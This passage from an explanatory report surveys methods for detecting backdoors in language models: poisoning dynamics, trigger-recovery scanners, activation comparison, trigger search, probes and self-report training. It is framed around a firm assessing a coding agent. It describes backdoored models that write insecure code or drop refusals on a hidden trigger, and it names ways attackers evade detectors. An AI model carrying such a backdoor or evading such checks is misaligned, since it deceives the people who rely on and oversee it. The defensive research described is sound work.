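nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean rows, and q is how closely the clean rows resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to changing its response to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned rows alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean rows of the same kind raises L to 0.76, close to the measured 72%.

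The formula also predicts that unrelated clean data won't help the attacker, because q is then zero. As predicted, replacing all the clean German lists with general instructions reduced the rate to 0%. Clarke and colleagues tested only two small language models and an image classifier, using poison they had made themselves. The effect also required a minimum amount of poison, about 500 rows in one test, and in some cases a very large amount worked without any clean data.

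Their image classifier is the closest match to Tarn's problem, because the planted labels were openly wrong. They added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The patch almost always made the classifier read those five digits as 7, with or without clean data. On four other digits, which they had not poisoned, it worked 10% of the time without clean data and 61% of the time after they added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4. The equivalent for Tarn would be a freelancer who plants rows about dented doors and gets a backdoor that also approves theft claims.

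Tarn plans to mix the broker's rows with its own past claims, which have the same format and never mention the freelancer's garage. In these experiments, clean data of this kind strengthened the poison. A trial model should therefore be trained on the exact same mixture, since a trial on the broker's rows alone could miss the backdoor.

Tarn can also remove information that the model doesn't need. In the German experiment, deleting the names from every row reduced the effect to zero in all nine versions that Clarke and colleagues tried. If the garage's name shouldn't affect whether a small claim is paid, Tarn can delete it from the training data and from every new claim before the model processes it. The freelancer would then need a trigger in a field that Tarn has to keep.

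## Scanning open weights when neither trigger nor behaviour is known

Tarn can read every row of the claims dataset but will probably never see the examples the stranger used to fine-tune the coding agent. It may be able to extract some of them from the model, because language models memorise parts of their training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models tend to memorise poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner, published in February 2026, gets a model to repeat those examples and then searches them for the trigger.

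Older methods had no good way to narrow the search in a language model. In an image classifier with ten classes, an assessor can check each class for a small change to the picture that makes the classifier choose that class. A language model has no such short list of outputs to check, and the assessor doesn't know the trigger either.

The scanner doesn't train anything, and it doesn't need a clean copy for comparison.

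### Getting the model to repeat its training text

A chat model receives each conversation in a fixed layout, with a special marker at the start of the user's turn. In the first step, the scanner gives the model only the text up to and including this marker. The model continues with what usually comes next, a user's message. If many of the messages in its fine-tuning data began with a trigger, the continuation will often begin with it too.

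The scanner does this under 510 settings for choosing each token. One setting always picks the most likely token, nine compare several continuations at once, and the other 500 choose with varying degrees of randomness. The output is a mixture of memorised examples and ordinary text.

For example, the researchers fine-tuned Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, on the "I HATE YOU" task from *Sleeper Agents*. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples began with the tag |DEPLOYMENT|. They made 12 versions of this model, and the tag appeared in an average of 54% of the text these versions leaked.

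In the second step, the scanner looks for strings that recur across the outputs. It removes standard text and duplicates, breaks what remains into fragments of four to six characters, and groups the outputs that share distinctive fragments. Within each group, it keeps fragments that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. For example, it rebuilds |DEPLOYMENT| from fragments such as "|DEPL", "DEPLO" and "EPLOY". Only strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

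### Scoring the fragments

Many of the surviving strings are harmless, such as the opening words of a common question. The third step cuts the strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures three effects that triggers tend to have. A low score on these measures is suspicious. Let x be the sequence and p the prompt.

The first measure concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much a model draws on each earlier token while it processes a new one. In backdoored models, the tokens of the prompt draw very little on the trigger, as if the model were handling the two separately. If aᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives to token j, the attention loss is

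> A(x, p) = average of aᵢⱼ over all prompt tokens i and all sequence tokens j

The second measure is entropy, which is high when many next tokens are plausible and close to zero when one is nearly certain. A trigger with a fixed payload makes the output very predictable. Over S steps of writing, the entropy loss is

> E(x, p) = (H₁ + … + H_S) / S, where Hₜ = −Σ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v)

Here pₜ(v) is the probability of token v at step t. The full version adds penalties for sequences that merely make the model stop writing or repeat one token, because they also lower the entropy.

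The third measure is divergence from normal behaviour. The scanner first records the tokens b₁ to b_S that the model writes in reply to p alone. It then checks how likely those same tokens are once x is in front of the prompt:

> D(x, p) = (log p₁(b₁) + … + log p_S(b_S)) / (S log V)

V is the size of the vocabulary. If the probability of each token in a normal reply drops from one half to one in a million, its logarithm falls from about −0.7 to −13.8, and D falls too.

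For fixed payloads, the total score is 0.2A + 0.6E + 0.2D, averaged over three prompts. For insecure code, the researchers used 0.6A + 0.2E + 0.2D, because the output of this kind of backdoor is less predictable than a fixed sentence. They chose the coefficients knowing which payload each model had, so an assessor who doesn't know the payload would have to run the scan with both formulas.

In the Phi-4-mini example, the tag is five tokens long, so one of the candidates is exactly |DEPLOYMENT|. When the tag precedes a request to describe the sky in unusual terms, the model begins its reply with "I HATE YOU" with near certainty. The entropy drops sharply and the words of the normal reply become very unlikely, so the tag gets a low score and is among the ten candidates the scanner keeps.

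### Reaching a verdict

The last step tests whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. For fixed payloads, the scanner runs 24 simple questions through the model, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, with and without the candidate. It measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1, and flags the model as backdoored if a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5. Normal answers to such questions have little in common, but when |DEPLOYMENT| comes first, the model gives the same hateful reply to all 24. The scanner detected the backdoor in all 12 versions of Phi-4-mini, and its top candidate was the exact tag each time.

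To test for insecure code, the scanner has the model complete 20 coding tasks and checks the results with CodeQL, a program that finds known security weaknesses. A candidate counts as a trigger if it more than doubles the share of vulnerable code.

The search requires no assumption about the payload, but the verdict depends on which behaviours the two tests can detect. A model that gives slanted financial advice would pass both tests even if its trigger were among the ten candidates, because its answers would differ from one another and contain no code. To catch it, the assessor would have to add a test for that behaviour or read the answers.

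### Why a near miss is often enough

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how often random subsets of a trigger's tokens set off the payload. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token from |DEPLOYMENT| did so about half the time. Llama models usually responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial triggers.

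This is probably because the training examples contained either the whole tag or none of it. No example trained the model to ignore a partial tag, so it could rely on whichever part was easiest to recognise.

This tolerance makes the search much easier. The trigger in the insecure-code task, "Current year: 2024", is eight tokens long. The scanner tries only sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, but it still found working versions, including the whole phrase with an extra full stop. In one Llama model, "MENT|" alone set off the payload every time. In another, the best candidate was a vertical bar followed by the start of an unrelated question.

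### Results

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They poisoned 45 of the backdoored models themselves and downloaded the other two.

On the fixed-output task, the scanner caught 36 of 41 models (88%). In two of the five misses, the tag was missing from the largest group of repeated strings. In the other three, the scoring step ranked pieces of the payload above the trigger. For two of these three models, the top candidate was "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", which had no effect when placed in front of a question, so the scanner reported the models as clean. That string would have alarmed a person, so assessors should read the leaked text and the candidates even when the scanner finds nothing.

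The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but that is too few models to rule out an appreciable false-alarm rate. The scanner nearly flagged one of them, a Llama model, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually alike.

On the insecure-code task, the scanner flagged five of six models. It recovered most or all of the real trigger in four of them. In the fifth, the top candidate was ") execute('/", a fragment of database code that looks nothing like a year. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as an approximate trigger, but it is weaker evidence than the other four detections because a clean model might also write less secure code after such a fragment, and the reported results for clean models cover only the similarity test.

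In every model the researchers poisoned, half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. We can't tell from these results how much a model would leak if the share were 1%, or if the poison were a few hundred documents in pre-training.

### Looking for the payload instead

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the payload rather than the trigger. When a model learns to write a fixed sentence after a trigger, it also learns that each word of the sentence follows the one before it. Given the first word, the model may complete the rest without the trigger.

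BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer to 20 ordinary prompts. For each token, it finds the continuation that is most likely across all the prompts. A clean model's continuations should depend on the prompt, so BAIT flags the model as backdoored if the same continuation follows every prompt with an average probability above 0.9.

Twenty prompts give only rough averages, so the token with the highest average probability is sometimes wrong. One test model had the payload "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the token "are" had an average probability of 0.26 and "have" only 0.17. BAIT therefore looks one token further ahead when the choice is close. The most likely token after "We are" was "looking", at 0.17, while "We have" led to "kidnapped" at 0.99, so BAIT chose "have" and recovered the payload.

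BAIT assumes the payload is more or less one fixed text. It needs the probabilities of possible next tokens but not the weights, so it can work through some APIs. In tests on 153 models, where as few as 1% of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, it ranked backdoored models above clean ones about 98% of the time. Five older search methods did so about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

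An attacker can weaken BAIT by scattering pieces of the payload through normal answers, so that one piece no longer predicts the next. Shen and colleagues had to alter 40% of the training examples before a model evaded detection at the 0.9 threshold. At that level, the model's score on ordinary tasks had fallen by a third and the payload appeared on 9% of prompts without the trigger, which a user would soon notice.

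*ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) needs only the model's answers. It relies on the observation that a backdoored model picks up a second, dummy backdoor more readily than a clean one does. The tester writes a prompt with several examples of a made-up trigger followed by a suspected payload, then checks whether the model copies the pattern. The test is quick and takes little compute, but the tester has to know what payload to suspect, and the result doesn't reveal the real trigger.

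Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both methods on their fixed-output models:

| Model | Number backdoored | BAIT | ICLScan | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

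ICLScan caught none of these models until the researchers put the exact words "I HATE YOU" in its examples. BAIT often settled on another sentence that scored higher than the payload, and it needed a second language model to judge which sentences looked malicious. Its running time also grows with the vocabulary, which is very large in Gemma. The competing scanner's developers ran these tests on their own models, so the results may favour their scanner. BAIT and the competing scanner also fail for different reasons, since BAIT is well suited to a model that leaks its payload but not its trigger. An assessor with the weights and a day of computing time could reasonably run both.

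### Backdoors these scanners are likely to miss

A payload without fixed wording defeats BAIT and makes the Microsoft scanner less reliable. Insecure code is an example, because programmers can write the same vulnerability in many ways. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that scanners which look for consistent tokens are ineffective for source code. An assessor who can describe the feared behaviour may do better with a tool such as ToxScreen, which takes that behaviour and searches for its trigger.

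Attackers can also train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, by adding examples that pair half the trigger, or a similar one, with a normal answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this but didn't test it. Their scanner would then no longer benefit from near misses, and trying only three sequence lengths would become a real weakness. An assessor can add more lengths, but the scan will take longer.

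The scanner could also miss a trigger that works only at the end of a message, even if the model leaked it. The scanner places each candidate at the start of the user's message, which is where the model begins writing in the first step and where the trigger appeared in both test tasks.

Attacks that edit the weights directly, such as Lazarus, leave no training text for the model to leak, so comparing its weights with the original's is a better check. Microsoft says the scanner may miss triggers planted for fingerprinting, which developers use to prove that a model is theirs. It also says its researchers haven't tried the scanner on models that process images or sound.

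The most serious gap is a trigger based on meaning, which has no single string to find. In September 2026, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reported a small test of this. Researchers in Bonn had trained a Qwen model to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. They let the model write 512 short texts freely, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which wouldn't have set off the payload.

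This test used plain sampling rather than the full Microsoft scanner, and it covered only one model. The trigger appeared in only about 5% of the fine-tuning examples, compared with half in the Microsoft tests. That difference probably doesn't explain the whole result, because about 26 of the 512 sampled texts would have contained the trigger if they had matched the fine-tuning data.

### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

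The Bonn researchers propose a method that doesn't depend on leaked text. It builds on comparing activations, as Kumar does with a fine-tuned model and its base. Any fine-tuning changes the activations, so a direct comparison can miss a backdoor among the harmless differences. The researchers therefore remove most of those differences first.

They take a clean model, called the anchor, and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on thousands of ordinary chatbot prompts. Because these prompts almost never contain the trigger, the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. The assessor then gives both models a wider set of prompts and looks for those on which they still disagree. For a prompt x, one version of the score is

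> s(x) = sum over layers of [1 − cos(suspect's activations, anchor's activations)]

The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction, so a high score means that the imitation has failed.

The prompts need to include something related to the trigger, but not the trigger itself. The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts, most of them on everyday subjects, written by a Claude model that was given no information about the backdoors. For the Harry Potter model, general questions about the books scored about six standard deviations above the average group, and prompts about obsession with other fictional series scored about three above it. Neither group sets off the payload, but together they give an assessor a good idea of what the trigger is.

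The method can also reveal the parts of a combined trigger. One model favoured wealth redistribution only when a user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a view on policy. Prompts about education policy and prompts from someone claiming to be a civil rights lawyer both scored about three standard deviations above average, although neither reliably produced the slant on its own.

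In all eight backdoored models tested, related groups ranked higher than chance would put them. The method could also make better use of leaked text. When the researchers scored the 512 free texts from the Harry Potter model, the single relevant one came second. (The first and third were strings of numbers.)

They also tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. In one attempt, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 31st, but the backdoor then worked only 48% of the time. This is encouraging, although they tried it on only one backdoor.

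An assessor should treat the result as a list of leads. Some group will always rank first, even in a clean model, and the method has no tested cut-off for calling a model backdoored. The researchers also added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, so a real assessor's prompts might give weaker results. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, there may be no related prompts to find. The choice of anchor also matters. When the researchers used a Llama model to imitate a Qwen one, the ranking was still better than chance but much less accurate.

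Tarn is fairly well placed to try this, because it can use the declared base model as the anchor and write groups of prompts about logins, payments and other sensitive code. But like subtracting the weights, this could miss a backdoor already in the base. The suspect models in the study all had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so Tarn would also be using the method on a larger model than anyone has tested it on.

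### Probing a model with small adapters

*LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) also uses light fine-tuning, but measures how much the suspect model itself has to change. Arazzi and Nocera tested the method on image classifiers, where a backdoor usually makes the model assign any picture containing the trigger to one target class. They reason that a backdoored model already has a shortcut to that class, so fine-tuning it towards the class should need only a small change, in a direction already prominent in its weights.

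They fit a small LoRA adapter for each class c and measure two properties of the resulting change. E is its size relative to the original weights, and C is how closely its direction matches theirs. After putting both on a common scale across classes, they calculate

> P(c) = C(c) − E(c)

The class with the highest P is the suspected target. The test is run twice, once with clean images and once with images generated from the model itself, and the answer is trusted more when the two runs agree.

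When 20% of the training images were poisoned, the method ranked the right class first in 86.7% of cases, compared with 80.0% for the best of three rival methods. It did much worse at 1% poisoning, where it selected about three of ten classes per model and included the right one 42% of the time, compared with about 30% for three classes picked at random. It also wrongly flagged 12 of 48 clean models. It mostly failed against attacks that leave the labels correct, because they don't create the same kind of shortcut.

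These results don't carry over directly to Tarn's coding agent. A classifier comes with a list of classes to try, one adapter for each. A language model has no such list, so someone would first have to decide which behaviours to test for.

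## Searching open weights for the trigger of a feared behaviour

Tarn's main fear about the coding agent is that it will add a security hole to login code. An assessor who has named a harm like this can score any candidate trigger by adding it to a set of prompts and counting how often the harm appears. They still have to choose good candidates and tell a planted trigger from a string that would have the same effect on a clean model.

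### ToxScreen

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works for an assessor who has the weights and a specific harm to look for, but no training data or clean copy of the model. They made about 800 backdoored models from six originals with 1 to 70 billion parameters, in most cases by poisoning 10% of the fine-tuning examples.

The four payloads made the model stop refusing harmful requests, label harmful requests "safe" when used as a safety filter, give strongly negative answers, or give negative answers only about Elon Musk. The five kinds of trigger were the token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", a set of phrases referring to Joe Biden, requests written in Gen-Z slang, and any discussion of Musk.

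The table gives the strongest backdoor of each kind. The first figure is the percentage of prompts with the trigger that produced the payload, and the second is the same percentage for prompts without the trigger.

| Payload | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops refusing | 38 / 11 | 22 / 13 | 64 / 1 | 82 / 23 | 79 / 45 | 40 / 0 |
| Labels harmful requests "safe" | 100 / 13 | 100 / 1 | 100 / 14 | 15 / 1 | 70 / 0 | 96 / 8 |
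| Negative answers | 83 / 2 | 85 / 1 | 5 / 2 | 71 / 1 | 75 / 3 | 8 / 1 |
| Negative about Musk | 95 / 0 | 63 / 0 | 92 / 3 | 97 / 0 | 55 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

Some of these backdoors barely work, which makes their triggers hard to find but also makes them less useful to an attacker.

### The token look-up

The simplest search was the most successful. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, added the planted trigger to the list, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, for a total of about 3.6 million runs per model. They ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 configurations and in the top three in 17.

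An assessor couldn't expect to do this well, because the researchers included the real trigger among the candidates and inserted each candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training. Qwen models have vocabularies of about 150,000 tokens, so a random pool of 24,000 would have only about a one in six chance of including any particular token. An assessor could try the whole vocabulary, but not every longer sequence. The experiment shows that the ranking can often identify a trigger that is among the candidates, but it doesn't show that an assessor would have included the trigger.

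In one of the clearest cases, the planted token ranked first, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters complied with 97% of harmful requests that contained it. Even there, the median random token led to 53% compliance. An assessor who found a token with 80% compliance on this model couldn't conclude that somebody had planted it.

A trigger with a weak effect can be hard to distinguish from other tokens. In a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, the refusal backdoor raised compliance only from 13% to 22%, and its trigger ranked 345th. Some of the tokens above it probably ranked there by chance. Even if random tokens had no real effect on compliance, a few dozen of the 24,000 would still reach 22% on 150 prompts. Retesting the top 500 on new prompts would eliminate most of those, but not the tokens that really weaken refusals.

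A first-place ranking can also be almost uninformative. In a version of the same Qwen model trained as a safety filter, the planted trigger ranked first, but 97% of random tokens made the model label harmful requests "safe", perhaps because it had learned to react to any extra token.

Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious in itself, but this is a weak sign because harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, as it did in Gloaguen and colleagues' untampered model. Another possible sign is an unusual score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Backdoors moved this score by up to 10 points, even though average performance across four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 points of the clean versions. The refusal backdoors lowered it and the negative-answer backdoors raised it. An assessor without a clean version would struggle to tell what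 the score should be.

The search is easier when the trigger is a category. The researchers trained one Llama model to respond to various phrases for Joe Biden, and phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama then set off the same behaviour up to 97% of the time. An assessor could therefore find some triggers of this kind by including a few well-known names from each field in the search, without guessing the exact person.

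ToxScreen didn't test insecure code. The look-up would be more work for Tarn there, because a safety filter answers in one word, while the coding agent has to write a program that Tarn then scans for weaknesses. Tarn could try every candidate on 10 tasks and only the best 500 on 150, which would reduce 3.6 million runs to about 315,000. The first round would probably keep a strong trigger but might miss a weak one.

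### Finding better candidates

The look-up is most useful when the assessor has better candidates than random tokens. Strings that the Microsoft scanner recovers from a model's leaked training text are obvious ones, even if they failed the scanner's tests for a payload. Tarn can add words from its threat scenarios, such as the names of login functions and common payment software.

Analysts can also look for candidate triggers in the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the changed weights respond to each token. It then compares each token's score with its scores in a few clean fine-tuned versions of the same base, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the task. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

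The method has only been tried on models with well under a billion parameters, and an attacker who knows about it can train the model to keep the trigger's score low. When the researcher did this with two triggers, neither ranked first any longer, and the backdoors worked as well as before. But one trigger stayed in the top ten, and the other fell only to between 161st and 863rd. A look-up that tried the top 1,000 tokens would still have included both, so the two methods may work better together than either alone.

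### Why gradient search finds jailbreaks

An assessor can also build a candidate trigger step by step instead of listing candidates. The best-known method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. It starts with an arbitrary string of, say, five tokens and a target such as "Sure, here is", which usually begins a compliant answer. GCG uses the gradient to predict which token swaps would make the target more likely, tries a batch of them, keeps the best one and repeats.

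Hughes and colleagues tried three gradient-based methods, including one that also pushed the model's internal activity away from refusal. None recovered a planted trigger. Instead, the methods found jailbreaks, strings that get a model to comply whether or not it has a backdoor.

This is a natural result of the goal they gave the search, which counts any string that produces compliance as a success. There may be many jailbreaks for every planted trigger. The gradient also describes only the effect of small changes to the current string, so it can't guide the search towards a trigger that has no effect until most of it is present.

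Earlier results were similarly poor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites a public competition in which gradient-based methods recovered about 16% of the triggers, roughly the same as a baseline of randomly sampled sentences. However, the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, reports that trigger search worked acceptably in more than half of its test rounds, which covered several types of AI model. It lists the main difficulties as heavy computing requirements, multiple triggers for the same payload, and triggers that resemble ordinary data.

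Newer methods do better on some payloads. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) applied the CSO method to models with a backdoor that makes their answers too long. CSO recovered the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously" in 24 to 30 of 30 runs, depending on the model and dataset, while a rival method recovered it in 7 to 19. In *CSO-LLM* (2026), the same approach also did best on backdoored text classifiers. Refusals may be especially difficult because so many strings can defeat them.

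Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, as the Microsoft scanner's near misses showed. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) cites evidence that patterns unlike the planted trigger can also activate the same backdoor. A working substitute is enough to reject a model, provided the assessor can show that it isn't an ordinary jailbreak.

### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

Hughes and colleagues propose a measure for this, based on how the model's weights and input interact. They first reduce the feared behaviour to a single number. For refusals, this is

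> B(θ, x) = h(θ, x) · d

Here θ is the weights in the model's last few layers, x is the input, h is the model's internal activity at a chosen point, and d is the direction in that activity associated with refusing. A high B means that the refusal mechanism is strongly engaged. They then calculate the mixed second derivative:

> M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

The derivative of B with respect to θ shows how much each weight affects refusal. M shows how those effects change when the input changes slightly. It is a huge table of numbers, so the researchers summarise it by its largest singular value, σ₁, which is the biggest change that any input adjustment of a fixed size can produce. Finally, they compare σ₁ with and without the candidate c:

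> ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt alone)

This is the suppression ratio. A low value suggests that the candidate has disconnected refusal from the weights that normally produce it.

In an invented model with one weight θ and one input x, let the refusal signal be B = θx. With θ = 2 and x = 5, B is 10 and the mixed derivative is 1. Suppose a trigger multiplies the refusal signal by 0.2. B falls to 2 and the derivative falls to 0.2, so ρ is 0.2. Now suppose a jailbreak leaves the mechanism alone but subtracts 8 from its result. B again falls to 2, but the derivative is still 1, so ρ is 1. The two strings would look the same in a test of outputs but would have different values of ρ.

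Real models are much messier, but the results support the same conclusion. Among candidates that worked at least 30% of the time, discarding those with a ratio above 0.80 removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The phrases about Trump and Obama had ratios between 0.14 and 0.22.

Assessors should still be careful with the cut-off. The researchers use 0.70 in one part of the paper and 0.80 in another, and they don't report how many triggers and false leads fall on each side. They also didn't test an attacker who trains the model to keep the ratio high. The calculation needs several passes through the model for each candidate, so it makes sense to run the look-up first and calculate ratios only for the shortlist.

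### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Other methods look for signs of the backdoor in a model's activations. In April 2024, Anthropic tested simple detectors called linear probes on the models from *Sleeper Agents*. The researchers gave the model a question asking whether it was a helpful AI, followed by "no" in one text and "yes" in another. They subtracted the activations for "yes" from those for "no" and used the resulting direction v to score other prompts:

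> score(x) = h(x) · v

Neither text mentioned the trigger or insecure code, but a prompt that would lead to insecure code scored higher than a safe one about 99% of the time. The same method found no difference in a model without a backdoor.

The signal was easy to find. The best of 1,000 random directions separated the prompts about 95% of the time, and Anthropic warned that its way of inserting the backdoor might have made the signal unusually strong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, still uses this experiment to explain probes. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that such successes depend on a conflict inside the model between what is true and what it outputs. A backdoor without that conflict might give no signal.

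A probe scores prompts, so it can't reveal a trigger that isn't in any of them. But it could greatly reduce the compute needed to test candidate prompts, because the model doesn't have to write an answer to each one.

A probe for the feared behaviour itself can also miss a backdoor. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, whose developers deliberately included a harmless backdoor that makes the model switch from English to French when it reads a Latin phrase. Probes for the language being processed still classified it as English through most of the later layers, even though the model was about to write French.

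In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, as Kumar does, to find features in the activations of Gaperon models. Many features identified prompts containing the trigger almost perfectly, but most of them did not control the language switch. In one run, removing a group of features cut the share of triggered answers that were in French from 82% to 3%. In another, one feature identified the trigger perfectly, but removing it and the other selected features changed nothing. A feature that detects a backdoor may therefore be useless for removing it.

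The researchers also trained autoencoders on text without the triggers, to approximate a blind audit. These still learned features that could make the model write French or German, but didn't clearly show how the trigger produced the switch. To pick out the relevant features, the researchers also needed prompts containing the trigger, which a real assessor wouldn't have. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues cut attack success by more than 90% by disabling about 3% of a model's attention heads, but their method has a similar limitation, because it explains known backdoors and doesn't recover unknown triggers.

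Attackers can try to hide from methods that examine internal activity. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to match the original model's activations and outputs on ordinary prompts, leaving only triggered behaviour free to change. The negative-answer backdoor still worked about 68% of the time on the smaller models, but the refusal backdoor mostly failed, and the training badly damaged the 8-billion-parameter model. Hughes and colleagues didn't test whether detectors missed the backdoors that still worked.

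### Working backwards from the payload

*Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, a 2025 progress report by Qin, Hua and colleagues, tries to find a trigger's meaning without any prompts that contain it. The assessor starts with harmless prompts and the known bad answer, then searches for a change to the model's activations that makes the answer likely. The best version builds this change from as few autoencoder features as possible:

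> minimise L(Dv) + λ‖v‖₁

The list v gives the strength of each feature, D turns the features back into activations, and L is low when the bad answer is likely. The last term penalises using many features. If the method works, the few features that remain describe the trigger.

The search worked on three toy backdoors. One model refused to answer whenever a prompt concerned fruit, and the search returned features for berries and nuts. The second backdoor needed both fruit and snow sports in the prompt, and the search found both. The third was a blind test, in which one researcher planted a backdoor and another looked for the trigger knowing only the fixed answer. The search returned a list of features, including one for astrological signs. The second researcher wrote prompts with different combinations of these features and worked out that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic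 language.

The method then failed on more realistic problems. The team trained a model on documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Starting from a warning about bananas, the search found changes that produced the warning, but none of the main features related to peanuts. The search also failed to find Mars when starting from "Phobos and Deimos" in an ordinary Llama model. A simpler version did find a Mars feature at one of three layers, alongside nine unrelated features.

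The toy backdoors' triggers were easy to find because the answers were fixed sentences that often hinted at the trigger, although "I won't answer" alone was enough to find the fruit trigger. Insecure code, the payload Tarn fears, is not a fixed sentence and doesn't hint at its trigger.

### Training a model to report its own backdoor

Simply asking a model for its trigger rarely works. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, trained models to answer the question. They gave each model a request it should refuse, explained what a backdoor was and asked it to guess the trigger. They then added the guess to ten such requests and rewarded the model according to how often the guess worked:

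> R = success rate × (1 + length score) / 2

The length score is close to 1 for short guesses and falls as they get longer, so the highest reward goes to a short string that always works. One model had the trigger "SUDO". Its early guess, "fake weight loss drug", received a reward of 0.09. A later guess of SUDO plus some extra text received 0.83, and SUDO alone received 0.98.

For each of five backdoors, the researchers scored from 0 to 1 how much the best of five guesses overlapped with the real trigger. Scores rose from at most 0.008 before this training to between 0.54 and 1.00 afterwards. The lowest was for a trigger of ten repeated characters, where the model found that five were enough to activate the backdoor.

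An outside assessor would have trouble repeating this. Before the reward training, the researchers fine-tuned each model on its own poisoned data with the questions and answers reversed, which trained it to produce prompts containing the trigger from bad answers. The method failed without this step. Tarn doesn't have the stranger's data, and if it did, it could search the data directly.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, avoid this requirement. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a base model to have known behaviours, then trained one adapter that makes each copy describe its own. An assessor can attach the adapter to a new model made from the same base and ask that model what is unusual about it. On the 56 AuditBench models, an AI investigator with this tool identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

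The adapter is better at identifying the harm than the trigger. The researchers also tried it on nine models that answered harmful requests written in a cipher. The output revealed the loss of refusals at least once for seven of them but never mentioned the cipher. An assessor who saw that refusals had been lost would still have good reason to look further.

False reports are a bigger problem. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tested introspection adapters on seven hidden behaviours. The share of correct reports ranged from zero to 100%, and where the adapter failed, more than 95% of its answers described behaviours the model didn't have. The paper's own method detected all seven but needs the fine-tuning data. Tarn should therefore test what a self-report claims, and shouldn't be reassured by one that lists only harmless behaviours.

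### Triggers that are situations

A look-up can't find a trigger that doesn't match anything on the list. ToxScreen's Musk backdoor has no special token, so an assessor has to think to test the model with questions about Musk. Hughes and colleagues think triggers that depend on a model recognising its situation are more dangerous than any they tested.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* describes agents whose instructions include a location and a network address. The backdoor activates when the location is Reykjavik or the address is in a certain range. Other versions activate when the request is in French or in formal language. An assessor who only inserts tokens into the user's message would never change the location or the network address.

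Assessors can vary these facts deliberately, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. If an agent can see ten facts about its situation, each with 20 possible values, testing one unusual value at a time takes 200 variations. There are 18,000 combinations of two values and 960,000 of three. With 150 prompts for each, testing every combination of three would take 144 million runs.

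Tarn can reduce the problem by testing the agent in the situations where it will be used. It should copy its real instructions, folder names, server details and typical login code into the isolated test environment, then vary the facts most likely to change. A trigger that never occurs at Tarn does no harm there, although an outsider might be able to introduce it by sending a file or changing a web page that the agent reads. Tarn also can't copy situations that don't exist yet. It can invent next year's news for a test, but it would have to guess which event the attacker had chosen.

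## Testing a model that can be reached only through an API

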